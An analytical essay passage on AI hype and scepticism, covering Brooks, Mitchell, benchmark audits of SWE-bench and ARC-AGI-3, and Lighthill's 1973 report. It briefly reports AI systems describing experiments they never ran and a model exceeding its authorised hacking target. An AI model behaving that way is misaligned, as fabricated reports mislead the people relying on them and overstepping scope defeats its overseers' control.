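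A name can also become accurate. McDermott allowed for this when he said the programmer was begging the question "until proven innocent". If a program can answer almost any question about an unfamiliar contract, it is reasonable to say that it reads contracts. Names deserve the most suspicion when they are chosen before there is evidence for them, as the title of a test is. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, made this point about ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which OpenAI's model had just done very well. He thought the result was impressive but not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task".

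### Demonstrations as proof

The second habit Brooks described is assuming that a machine that does a task well also has the related abilities a person would have. He illustrated it with a stranger giving directions in a foreign city. If her directions are clear, a visitor can reasonably assume that she also knows how to pay on the bus, because people who know one of these things usually know the other. Similarly, a person who can label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the label but could not answer those questions.

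The first-step fallacy goes back to the start of the field. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a rudimentary ancestor of today's neural networks. The *New York Times*, as Mitchell quotes it, called this the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Another mistake is to assume that a program that masters Go has done the hard part, because people find Go harder than conversation. Mitchell argues that what people find easy is often harder for machines, because people are mostly unaware of how much work their brains do when they see, walk or talk. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a machine.

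Demonstrations can at least refute negative predictions, as Bellman pointed out. A success on one task is also stronger evidence of ability on others if abilities tend to improve together, and in current models they often do. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows the new model outscoring its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test with scores for both, in fields from chemistry to cybersecurity. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found less even results, with declines in customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

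Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a harder test of how far success carries over, giving nine AI systems 15 open problems set by scientists at US national laboratories. Inc. Russia reported that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' requirements. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because the system described work it had not done. Astra did best, with 11 papers free of such violations. But Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

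### The coding test that OpenAI abandoned

A test score is a kind of demonstration, and it can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model could fix real software bugs. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version, three engineers to each problem, and published the best 500 in August 2024. AI companies quoted the scores whenever they released a model.

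In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Engineers audited 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their hidden tests or descriptions. For example, one problem's hidden tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a programmer could fix the bug perfectly and still fail. The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI chose to audit, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test.

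Those flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found one that makes them look better. The problems come from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI checked had seen at least some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, could recite the details of one problem and its solution from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. On one of them, its written reasoning shows that it recalled a parameter from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the bug report didn't mention it. Thirty-one problems are worth about six percentage points, as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether leaked answers caused that gain.

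OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the test consists of broken problems that the best model passed. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because some problems had hidden tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass.

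OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, so it has an interest in which tests people trust. But the audit it published undermined its own earlier advice, and outsiders can check the examples it gives. Other audits have found fewer problems. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on two University of Colorado researchers who ran twelve models through 5,406 questions from MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice exam for language models, and found 63 wrong answers in the official key. That is just over 1% of the questions, which matters when two leading models are a point apart but hardly at all when one scores 50% and the other 90%.

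### Two scores for one model

When the best models were scoring under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games and the accompanying reasoning to see where they went wrong. OpenAI studied its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that much of the confusion came from the harness that connected models to the games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester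 scored 48%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used the same settings for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's settings. OpenAI's launch post gives only the higher figure and mentions the changed settings in a footnote. Its table lists the 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both measured in the standard harness, so Astra appears to have gained 92 points on Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous, and admits that the site's own launch coverage printed the misleading comparison.

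The right score depends on the claim being made. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with a rival's model because it treats both alike. But OpenAI has a good case when Astra is compared with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while a model that loses its reasoning after each move cannot. ARC Prize argues that a true AGI should be able to overcome this by writing itself good notes.

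The high score is still hard to interpret. ARC Prize's results show that Astra reached 96.7% in the friendlier harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard one. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness. If that result holds up, a score of 99.9% in a helpful harness doesn't distinguish Astra from Claude Opus 5, which OpenAI's table shows 70 points behind.

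None of this shows that skill at puzzle games amounts to human-level AI. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. At the launch press conference, Greg Brockman of OpenAI nevertheless suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* observes that the written announcement doesn't include this claim. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, and its GDPval test consists of professional tasks that experts write and grade. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, covering 44 occupations, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on it. A buyer might reasonably care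 more about that result than about the puzzle game scores.

According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, however, the research firm Forrester classed the same model, Astra, as an early form of "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester also said the learning lasts only for a single session and the collaboration is unreliable.

### Possibility as forecast

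Feigenbaum and Feldman, whom Dreyfus compared to alchemists, had argued that nobody had shown an insurmountable obstacle on the way to human intelligence. If they were right, human-level AI may be possible, but nothing follows about whether it will take ten years or five hundred. Readers can easily miss the move from a claim about possibility to one about timing because forecasters seldom state both.

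Mitchell quotes an example from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Hinton reasoned that a machine would probably need human-level resources to understand documents as people do. Brains have trillions of connections and the largest networks then had billions, so the field was "a few orders of magnitude off", but he was sure that "the hardware people will fix that". His argument holds only if hardware keeps improving for long enough and size is the main thing missing.

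Brooks used himself as a cautionary example about the first premise. When he was raising money for his laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors how much music a $400 iPod could hold. Its capacity had roughly doubled each year, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, an iPod in 2017 would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year held 256. Growth slowed because people had room for all their music and photographs and there was no money in selling them more, not because of a physical limit.

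Mitchell objected mainly to the second premise. She argued that human thinking depends on having a body, with its senses, movements and emotions, so matching the brain's computing capacity would leave out much of intelligence. She also criticized a philosopher's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. But the philosopher had added the warning "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and gave no date. Whether or not Mitchell is right about bodies, the estimate is a good example of discussing what is possible without forecasting it.

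Hinton's version is also stronger than it looks, because he named a quantity and said how large the gap was, which gave critics something to dispute. Engineers later built far larger networks, and these handle documents much better than the old ones did. Better methods and more data also helped, so the result doesn't prove that size was what mattered. But someone who had dismissed his remark as a fallacy and expected little from scale would have made the worse forecast. The fact that something is possible is weak evidence about when it will happen, but it becomes more useful when someone adds a measured gap and a reason to expect that gap to close.

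### Shifting the burden of proof

In the bluntest form of the fourth habit, an optimist challenges a doubter to name one thing that a machine will never do. If the doubter can't, the optimist claims to have won the argument.

Brooks described something similar in debates about AGI. He said that when people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, he answered, "That is not an argument." He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play music and display his own *Principia*, but have no idea how it worked. He might suppose it could run forever, as prisms do, or turn lead into gold. Brooks argued that when a technology is far enough from anything we understand, we don't know its limits and can't refute any claim about its powers. He doesn't identify who told him he didn't understand AGI, so we have only his account.

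The challenge is unfair because it asks for proof that something will never happen, and a person who can't supply that proof may still have excellent reasons to doubt that it will happen by 2030. Anyone who predicts a date or says "never" should give evidence for the claim. Dreyfus said "never" and couldn't supply the evidence.

The question would be better if it asked which task someone expects machines to fail at, and until when. ARC Prize made roughly this kind of prediction before launching ARC-AGI-3. It tested about 500 members of the public and guessed that even a machine that solved a game would need many more moves than people to learn it. Astra, in the friendlier harness, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels it was compared on, and ARC Prize reported that its guess had not held for the best models. Researchers complain that other sceptics don't concede so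 readily and stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect.

### Which criticisms have weakened

Brooks wrote in 2017 that AI systems were "incredibly narrow", and that each new kind of problem needed its own code, its own data and a lot of preparation by researchers or engineers. That was fair at the time, but it is badly out of date for models like Astra, which people can use on a spreadsheet, a contract or a problem about prime numbers without rebuilding anything. Today's models can also answer his questions about Frisbees. Brooks described the success of deep learning as an isolated event that took thirty years. He allowed for more such events, but gave his readers little reason to expect the progress of the next nine years.

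His underlying warning about performance and competence has lasted better. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still counted confusing the two among the four most relevant errors Brooks described, and the Carnegie Mellon papers illustrate it well. A human scientist able to tackle an open problem in plasma physics would know not to report experiments that never took place, but a current AI system able to tackle the same problem might not.

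Mitchell's point about easy and hard things, known as Moravec's paradox, is still a useful warning about physical work but is now a poor guide to language. She listed conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the things that people do without thinking but that are hardest for machines. Machines have since become fluent in conversation, while robots still struggle with much of what a small child can do.

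Mitchell's argument about bodies has weakened most. Systems without bodies now do much of the intellectual work that she had reason to think would need one. She could answer that they still lack a person's integrated common sense, and their odd failures give her some support. But she also used the argument to dismiss a worry of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that a very capable machine might pursue a goal in ways no sensible person would accept. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a difficult or impossible hacking task without its usual safeguards, and the model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. Sol is not a superintelligence, and OpenAI reports that Astra did this in none of its runs. Still, a model can evidently have considerable skill and poor judgement about limits.

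### What the critics want changed

Savannah Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, treats researchers as both a source and victims of AI hype, and proposes remedies for researchers, regulators and the public. Olteanu and colleagues argue that the field defines rigour too narrowly, as the correct use of mathematical and computational methods. They say researchers should also examine the background knowledge and values behind their choice of problem, define their concepts, report their work properly and draw only the conclusions that the evidence supports. The Astra case shows why this broader view of rigour is useful. OpenAI had objected to ARC Prize's standard harness, but ARC Prize ran the games with both that harness and another, and published both scores. The faults were in OpenAI's reporting, which mixed the two harnesses in one table, and in the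 inference from puzzle games to AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. They propose pursuing several specific goals instead, with more disciplines and communities helping to choose them. Specific goals would make testing easier, because it is much easier to check whether a program fixes bugs than whether it is generally intelligent. They would help less with timeline predictions, because governments and workers will want to know when machines can do nearly all intellectual work, whether or not researchers are aiming at that.

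Critics of benchmarks propose practical fixes. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on the subject, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes one norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish audit results, the unstated requirements in the hidden tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would have exposed both faults in SWE-bench Verified. It would also have taken a lot of work, since OpenAI needed at least six engineers to review each of the 138 problems it audited.

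Companies could more easily adopt a rule that they must state what changed whenever they revise a score. *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The Next Web reports that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, who suggested the rule to *Fortune*, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch for innocent reasons. ARC Prize has already changed its own practice and says its leaderboard will list the results from both harnesses and mark the conditions for each.

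## Do the sceptics argue by better rules?

The habits that Brooks and Mitchell criticised mostly make human-level AI look closer than the evidence warrants. Sceptics have habits that make it look further away. The best known is the AI effect. People usually credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with its shortest statement: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

Chess is the standard example. In 1965, Dreyfus cited it as something digital computers could hardly do. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, writes in the essay *The Mimicry Trap* that people reclassified chess as "mere calculation" after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a sceptic who says that computers mastered tasks like chess through "brute force rather than general cognition".

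A recent example is the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace arguments about whether machines think with a test of whether a machine's conversation passes for a person's. Gilestro cites a 2024 experiment in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people for people 67% of the time. A year later GPT-4.5, with suitable instructions, passed Turing's original version, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Gilestro says critics responded by largely abandoning the test.

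Some critics had rejected the Turing test long before GPT-4.5 passed it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man who knew no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, and would still understand nothing. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looked up every reply in a gigantic table. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that the press and researchers would "mature beyond" the test, adding "I wish, I really wish". None of them rejected the test because GPT-4.5 had passed it. Gilestro doesn't name anyone who endorsed the test beforehand and rejected it afterwards. Such people probably exist, but sceptics as a group can seem to change their standards even when no individual does, because each success quiets some of them and leaves those whose objections it didn't address.

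### Moved or corrected

A sceptic who drops a test after a machine passes it may be protecting a conclusion, or may have learned that the test was a poor sign of intelligence. To judge which, it helps to check what the sceptic said about the test beforehand, and whether the reason for dropping it leads to any prediction that could turn out false.

The usual reason for dropping chess as a test is that Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions. That reason does well on the second check, because it implied that Deep Blue would be useless at nearly everything else, and it was. Chess had turned out to be a poor sign of general intelligence, so dropping it was a correction. OpenAI's rejection of SWE-bench Verified was also a correction, because the company identified broken problems and leaked answers that outsiders could examine. By contrast, a critic who says that a machine "only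 seems to understand" but expects it to keep giving the right answers has predicted nothing.

Anyone who thought that championship chess required general intelligence was wrong. Even if it is fair for them to correct that view, they have reason to be less confident about the next task they say requires it.

Gilestro offers a checklist of seven questions for spotting bad arguments of this kind. The most useful are what evidence would change the critic's mind, whether the critic would apply the same standard to people, and whether the critic has dropped an earlier test without a principled reason. Gilestro also counts it as a warning sign when a critic dismisses a performance because of how the system produced it, or regards learning from training data as contamination. These two criteria are too broad, since OpenAI rightly did both when it found that GPT-5.2 had recalled a parameter from a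 program's release notes.

Gilestro goes further and calls the contamination objection "unfalsifiable by design", since a critic can always say that a model met something similar in training. But he also describes a good way to test it. Researchers gave a mathematics system built on Google's Gemini 700 open problems from a collection of Paul Erdős's conjectures. The system produced five apparently new solutions that mathematicians confirmed, and the researchers searched its reasoning for signs that it had retrieved them. This search couldn't rule out every indirect route from the published literature, but it could make copying a less likely explanation. A sceptic who asks for this kind of check is raising an objection that evidence can address.

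### The mimicry trap

Gilestro's larger complaint is that sceptics judge people and machines by different standards. We take a person's bar exam pass as evidence of legal reasoning, but when GPT-4 passed, critics accepted the score and denied that it was evidence of legal reasoning. He calls this the mimicry trap. Critics stop asking what a system does and ask what it is instead. Once they decide that it is the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent, they treat any improvement in its performance as better mimicry.

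Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of situations, especially new ones, and leaves consciousness aside. We credit crows and octopuses with some intelligence because of how they behave, although an octopus's nervous system is very unlike ours. He thinks a machine's behaviour should likewise count as evidence of intelligence, though not proof.

Gilestro traces the pattern back to Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston. Printers refused her poems in 1772 because they did not believe she could have written them. As Gilestro tells it, eighteen prominent men questioned her and vouched for her authorship, but Thomas Jefferson later dismissed the poems as imitation. Gilestro says that the moral situations are not comparable and that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning. The form also differs in an important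 way, because nobody had a good reason to think that Wheatley's mind worked differently from any other poet's, whereas engineers build and train language models in ways quite unlike a human upbringing. It is reasonable to ask how a model gets its answers, provided the critic hasn't decided the answer beforehand.

His best modern case is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, who asked six language models and a group of people to judge the credibility of news sites. They compared the answers with expert ratings from the company NewsGuard. The models agreed with the experts on 85–97% of the unreliable sites, while the people did about as well as chance. The researchers nevertheless coined the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking. Gilestro objects that they treated the people's failure as a sign that people use "different and less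 consistent indicators", and the models' success as a kind of illness. He has a point about the wording, but whether the researchers were also wrong about the models depends on how the models reached their judgments.

### The same answer by different means

The sceptic replies that two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, and that the reasons matter. A student who guesses correctly hasn't shown that she can do the sum. Similarly, a language model may rate a famous news site correctly because it has read a lot of what people say about it. The model might then do badly on a site that opened last week, which a careful person would judge by looking up the owner and checking a few stories. If so, the model's success on famous sites is poor evidence that it can judge credibility in general.

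Gilestro concedes that this objection has "genuine force" and says the answer is to test models on unfamiliar cases. He adds that human experts often work by association too. Nobody calls it mere statistics when an experienced doctor recognises an illness from its likeness to earlier cases without being able to say exactly how.

He is less convincing when he says we never ask successful people to prove they succeeded for the right reasons. Teachers ask pupils to show their working, and examiners take away their phones to prevent cheating. We do usually ask for less evidence from people, but we have long experience of which abilities go together in people, and much less of which go together in language models. Asking for more evidence from a model is therefore not a double standard in itself, but it becomes one when the sceptic won't say how much would be enough.

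We already have some evidence about how machines produce their answers. Block's table of replies would be larger than the observable universe, so no real machine works that way. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Gilestro estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model can't be storing all of that text word for word, but it could be storing some of it, as Gemini 3 Flash evidently did with SWE-bench.

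In another experiment, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They then found that its internal activity tracked which pieces were where. The model had learned something about the game that produced the lists, which is more than stitching together familiar sequences. This refutes the crudest account of language models, but a result from one board game does not show that they understand the world as people do.

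Sceptics also make too much of single failures. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two Rs, and many people took this as proof that chatbots didn't understand language. But a language model receives text in chunks of several letters, so it has to infer the spelling. Gilestro notes that few people can multiply 347 by 892 in their heads, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand arithmetic. Inferring a general inability from one bad performance is the reverse of the error Brooks describes about performance and competence.

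### Brooks puts dates on his doubts

Few sceptics say in advance what would prove them wrong and when. Brooks did, on 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*. He covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score his predictions every January until 2050. Most give a year before which something will not happen, and some give a year by which it will. He labelled the rest "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He has kept the original wording in his tables and added comments beside it. He also left out a prediction he nearly made, about Bitcoin falling to $200, because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

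Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He had good grounds for this on cars. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none has come true. He had also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, which some readers thought far too pessimistic. In 2025, electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US sales.

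His doubts about robots have held up too. He said nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps before 2026, and nobody did. On AI, he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. He counts large language models as a correct match. ChatGPT became widely known in 2023, and the paper that introduced the design behind such models had appeared in June 2017.

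He marks some of his own predictions as failures. He predicted that a conversational agent with a long memory for context and no recognisable stock patterns would exist in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and be on sale in 2025. He says this was too optimistic, because chatbots talk well but need some further mechanism for remembering. A reader who thinks today's chatbots remember well enough would count the prediction as correct. He also predicted more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, but Blue Origin, one of the two companies in the business, suspended its flights in January.

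Brooks says he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times after its first eight years and 582 times after another eight.

He doesn't discuss the larger omission in his 2018 list, which has no entry for machines that write software, pass professional exams or prove theorems. Progress since then has been fastest in those areas. Most of his AI entries concern robots in the physical world, where progress has been slow. Nearly every entry can therefore be accurate while the list as a whole gives a poor picture of the following eight years. Sceptics are not alone in underestimating progress, since panels of forecasters have done the same with test scores.

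### Brooks marks his own work

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks called the yearly review of his predictions a "self appraisal". It is far more open than most self-appraisals. He published the predictions with their dates, so anyone can mark them again, and a stricter examiner would change some of the marks.

The driverless taxi is the hardest case. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Brooks (2025) introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of simply marking himself too pessimistic. It covers things that seem to have arrived but depend on help the companies don't advertise. When a Waymo car gets stuck, for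 example, people in a remote centre can tell it what to do.

Brooks has a better case here than a sceptic who simply moves a standard. In 2018 "self-driving" generally meant that nobody outside the car was helping it, and he had objected to remote helpers a year before he created the category. His reason can also be tested, because if the cars rely on remote staff, many should get stuck when they all need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent requests to staff to confirm what to do at some of the dark junctions, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but it had to suspend the service.

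Passengers could hail driverless cars years before Brooks predicted they could. He points out that Waymo doesn't always drop people where they ask, so the service isn't quite the one he described. A neutral judge might consider his prediction half right.

In July, Brooks (2026) revised the exercise in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, dropping the long tables and marking seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open. One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This prediction still looks safe even though he agreed to count services with remote helpers. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. But he still excludes such services from his 2032 prediction, which would be in serious trouble if he counted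 them, explaining that "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions".

Brooks was also generous to himself about language models. He predicted something "beyond deep learning", but he explains that language models are built on deep networks with many more layers. Although they are certainly the next big thing, it is hard to see how they are beyond deep learning.

The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him. New technology tends to arrive late, so a "no earlier than" prediction is fairly safe, and it counts as fully correct however late the technology arrives. For example, Brooks said there would be no motorway lane for closely spaced, communicating driverless cars before 2024. He was right, but "no earlier than 2040" would also have been right so far, and there are still no plans for such a lane. Only six of his fourteen entries on robotics and AI name a year when something should have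 happened, and three of those six are about academics and journalists discussing the limits of deep learning. However, "no earlier than" was a bolder prediction in 2018, when executives were promising self-driving cars within a few years.

### What sceptics said about language models

Other sceptics have made claims about language models that can now be partly tested. Gilestro quotes a 2023 paper by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, who pointed to the models' failures at "simple mathematics" and "trivial logical inferences" and to their inability to pass the Turing test. That was a fair description of many models at the time, but a poor guide to what later models could do. In 2025 a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal performance, and GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test.

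Floridi's main conclusion survived, because it never depended on those failures. He held that language models lack "any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability", even though their writing is often indistinguishable from a person's. On Gilestro's reading, Floridi defines intelligence as dealing with meanings and says language models deal only with the form of texts. If so, no exam result could support or refute his conclusion.

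The most famous sceptical claim comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" that put words together "without any reference to meaning". They were writing mainly about models much weaker than today's. If the claim implies that nothing inside a model corresponds to what its text is about, the Othello experiment shows that it is wrong. If "meaning" requires experience of the world or an intention to communicate, the experiment doesn't test it, and this weaker version needs a definition before anybody can.

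Brooks has made vague claims as well. On 1 January 2024 he wrote that there "may be yet another AI winter" coming soon, meaning a collapse of funding and interest like those the field had suffered before. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) repeated the warning. Two years later Brooks described AI as at the peak of popular hype, so the winter had not come. But he had only said "may", so he cannot be shown to be wrong, and neither can Anthropic, which said "could emerge as soon as".

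A year after the winter warning, Brooks wrote that "we are not on the verge of the elimination of coding as a job." He said the same about replacing scientists with AI programs. Both claims still stand in late 2026, because companies employ programmers and no paper in the Carnegie Mellon test met all the scientists' requirements. But "on the verge" has no deadline. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers is mid 2028, three and a half years after Brooks wrote, so both men could turn out to be right.

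Brooks's newest predictions, which run to the start of 2036, are harder to mark than his old ones. In 2018 he said that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He now says that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects useful language models to have "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". Whoever marks these predictions must decide what counts as "pathetic" or "lots", and so far Brooks does the marking himself.

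## Where do these habits come from?

Brooks has published eight years of scores for his own predictions, and he still tends to judge doubtful cases in his own favour. AI companies do the same with their test results. Any explanation of these habits therefore has to cover both sceptics and optimists, although most explanations began as complaints about one side.

These habits have three possible explanations, and evidence could count against any of them. A common one is money, since researchers who promise more may get more funds and staff. If so, people with nothing to gain should promise less. Another is rivalry inside the field, where the winning group gets to say what past results proved. In that case, the accepted meaning of those results should change when a different group gains power, even though the results stay the same. People may also bring a view of history to the subject and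 extrapolate trends to fit it. Their forecasts should then change slowly, because few people revise their view of history from one year to the next.

### An outsider reports on British AI

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. Its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading about the field and consulting people in and around it. The American computer scientist John McCarthy observed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and listed many authors without citing any papers.

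The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided AI into computer models of the brain, advanced automation such as machine translation, and a "bridge" between the two that Lighthill called building robots. The bridge included programs that played chess, held conversations or tried to solve problems of any kind. Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had made respectable but disappointing progress, and that the bridge was failing.

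Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step faces ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, and an eleventh step multiplies that number by ten. A computer ten times as fast can therefore search only one step further in the same time. Lighthill found that programs did well only when people had supplied them with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the programs' rules for judging a position.

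Lighthill also compared old forecasts with results, partly because "able and respected scientists" were still sending him new ones. They told him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He was right to doubt those dates, but he was less reliable on particular tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but neural networks were reading handwritten cheques by the late 1990s.

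If money encourages large promises, we would expect to find them in forecasts like these, which the scientists sent to a man advising a funding body. But the scientists may have believed every word. Lighthill described how money can distort a debate without anyone lying. Where military agencies or similar bodies pay for research, he wrote, scientists commonly "close their ranks" and avoid disagreeing in public, in the hope of increasing the total funds for science. As a result, nobody corrects the enthusiasts. Lighthill gave no examples, but this could plausibly explain how a bad forecast survives among people who know better.

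### What the replies show about money

The council printed four replies with Lighthill's report. The writers had different interests, so their replies are a rough test of whether people argued for whatever would benefit them.

Donald Michie's response to Lighthill fits the money explanation well. Michie had founded Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh, and had the most to lose. He complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, and wrote that the choice of problems "should be left to the research workers themselves". He ended by arguing for importing an American computer and building up British software for AI.

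Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, fits this explanation less well. He defended the work that Lighthill had condemned, arguing that it had its own scientific aim, to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour. He thought the failure of the "wilder forecasts" was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. It would have been remarkable, he wrote, if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of evolution in twenty-five years. Sutherland asked for generous long-term support for good people. But he also told the council things that somebody who only wanted money for British AI would have left out: that Britain had little first-class basic AI research, that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending £1 million straight away would not be profitable.

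Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill. He argued that AI researchers took credit for programming ideas that others had known for years, and that AI was too mixed a collection of activities to deserve "privileged access to the money tap". The council paid for AI out of its computer science funds, so Needham's colleagues had reason to want less of that money spent on AI. Self-interest could therefore explain his doubts as easily as Michie's enthusiasm. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh like Michie, accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology and defended it mainly as a way to make theories of the human mind precise.

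The council's funding did depend on the field's reputation. According to an overview published with the online edition of Lighthill's report, British academics and the council suffered a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another major programme until a meeting in September 1982 led to the inclusion of AI in the government's Alvey Programme.

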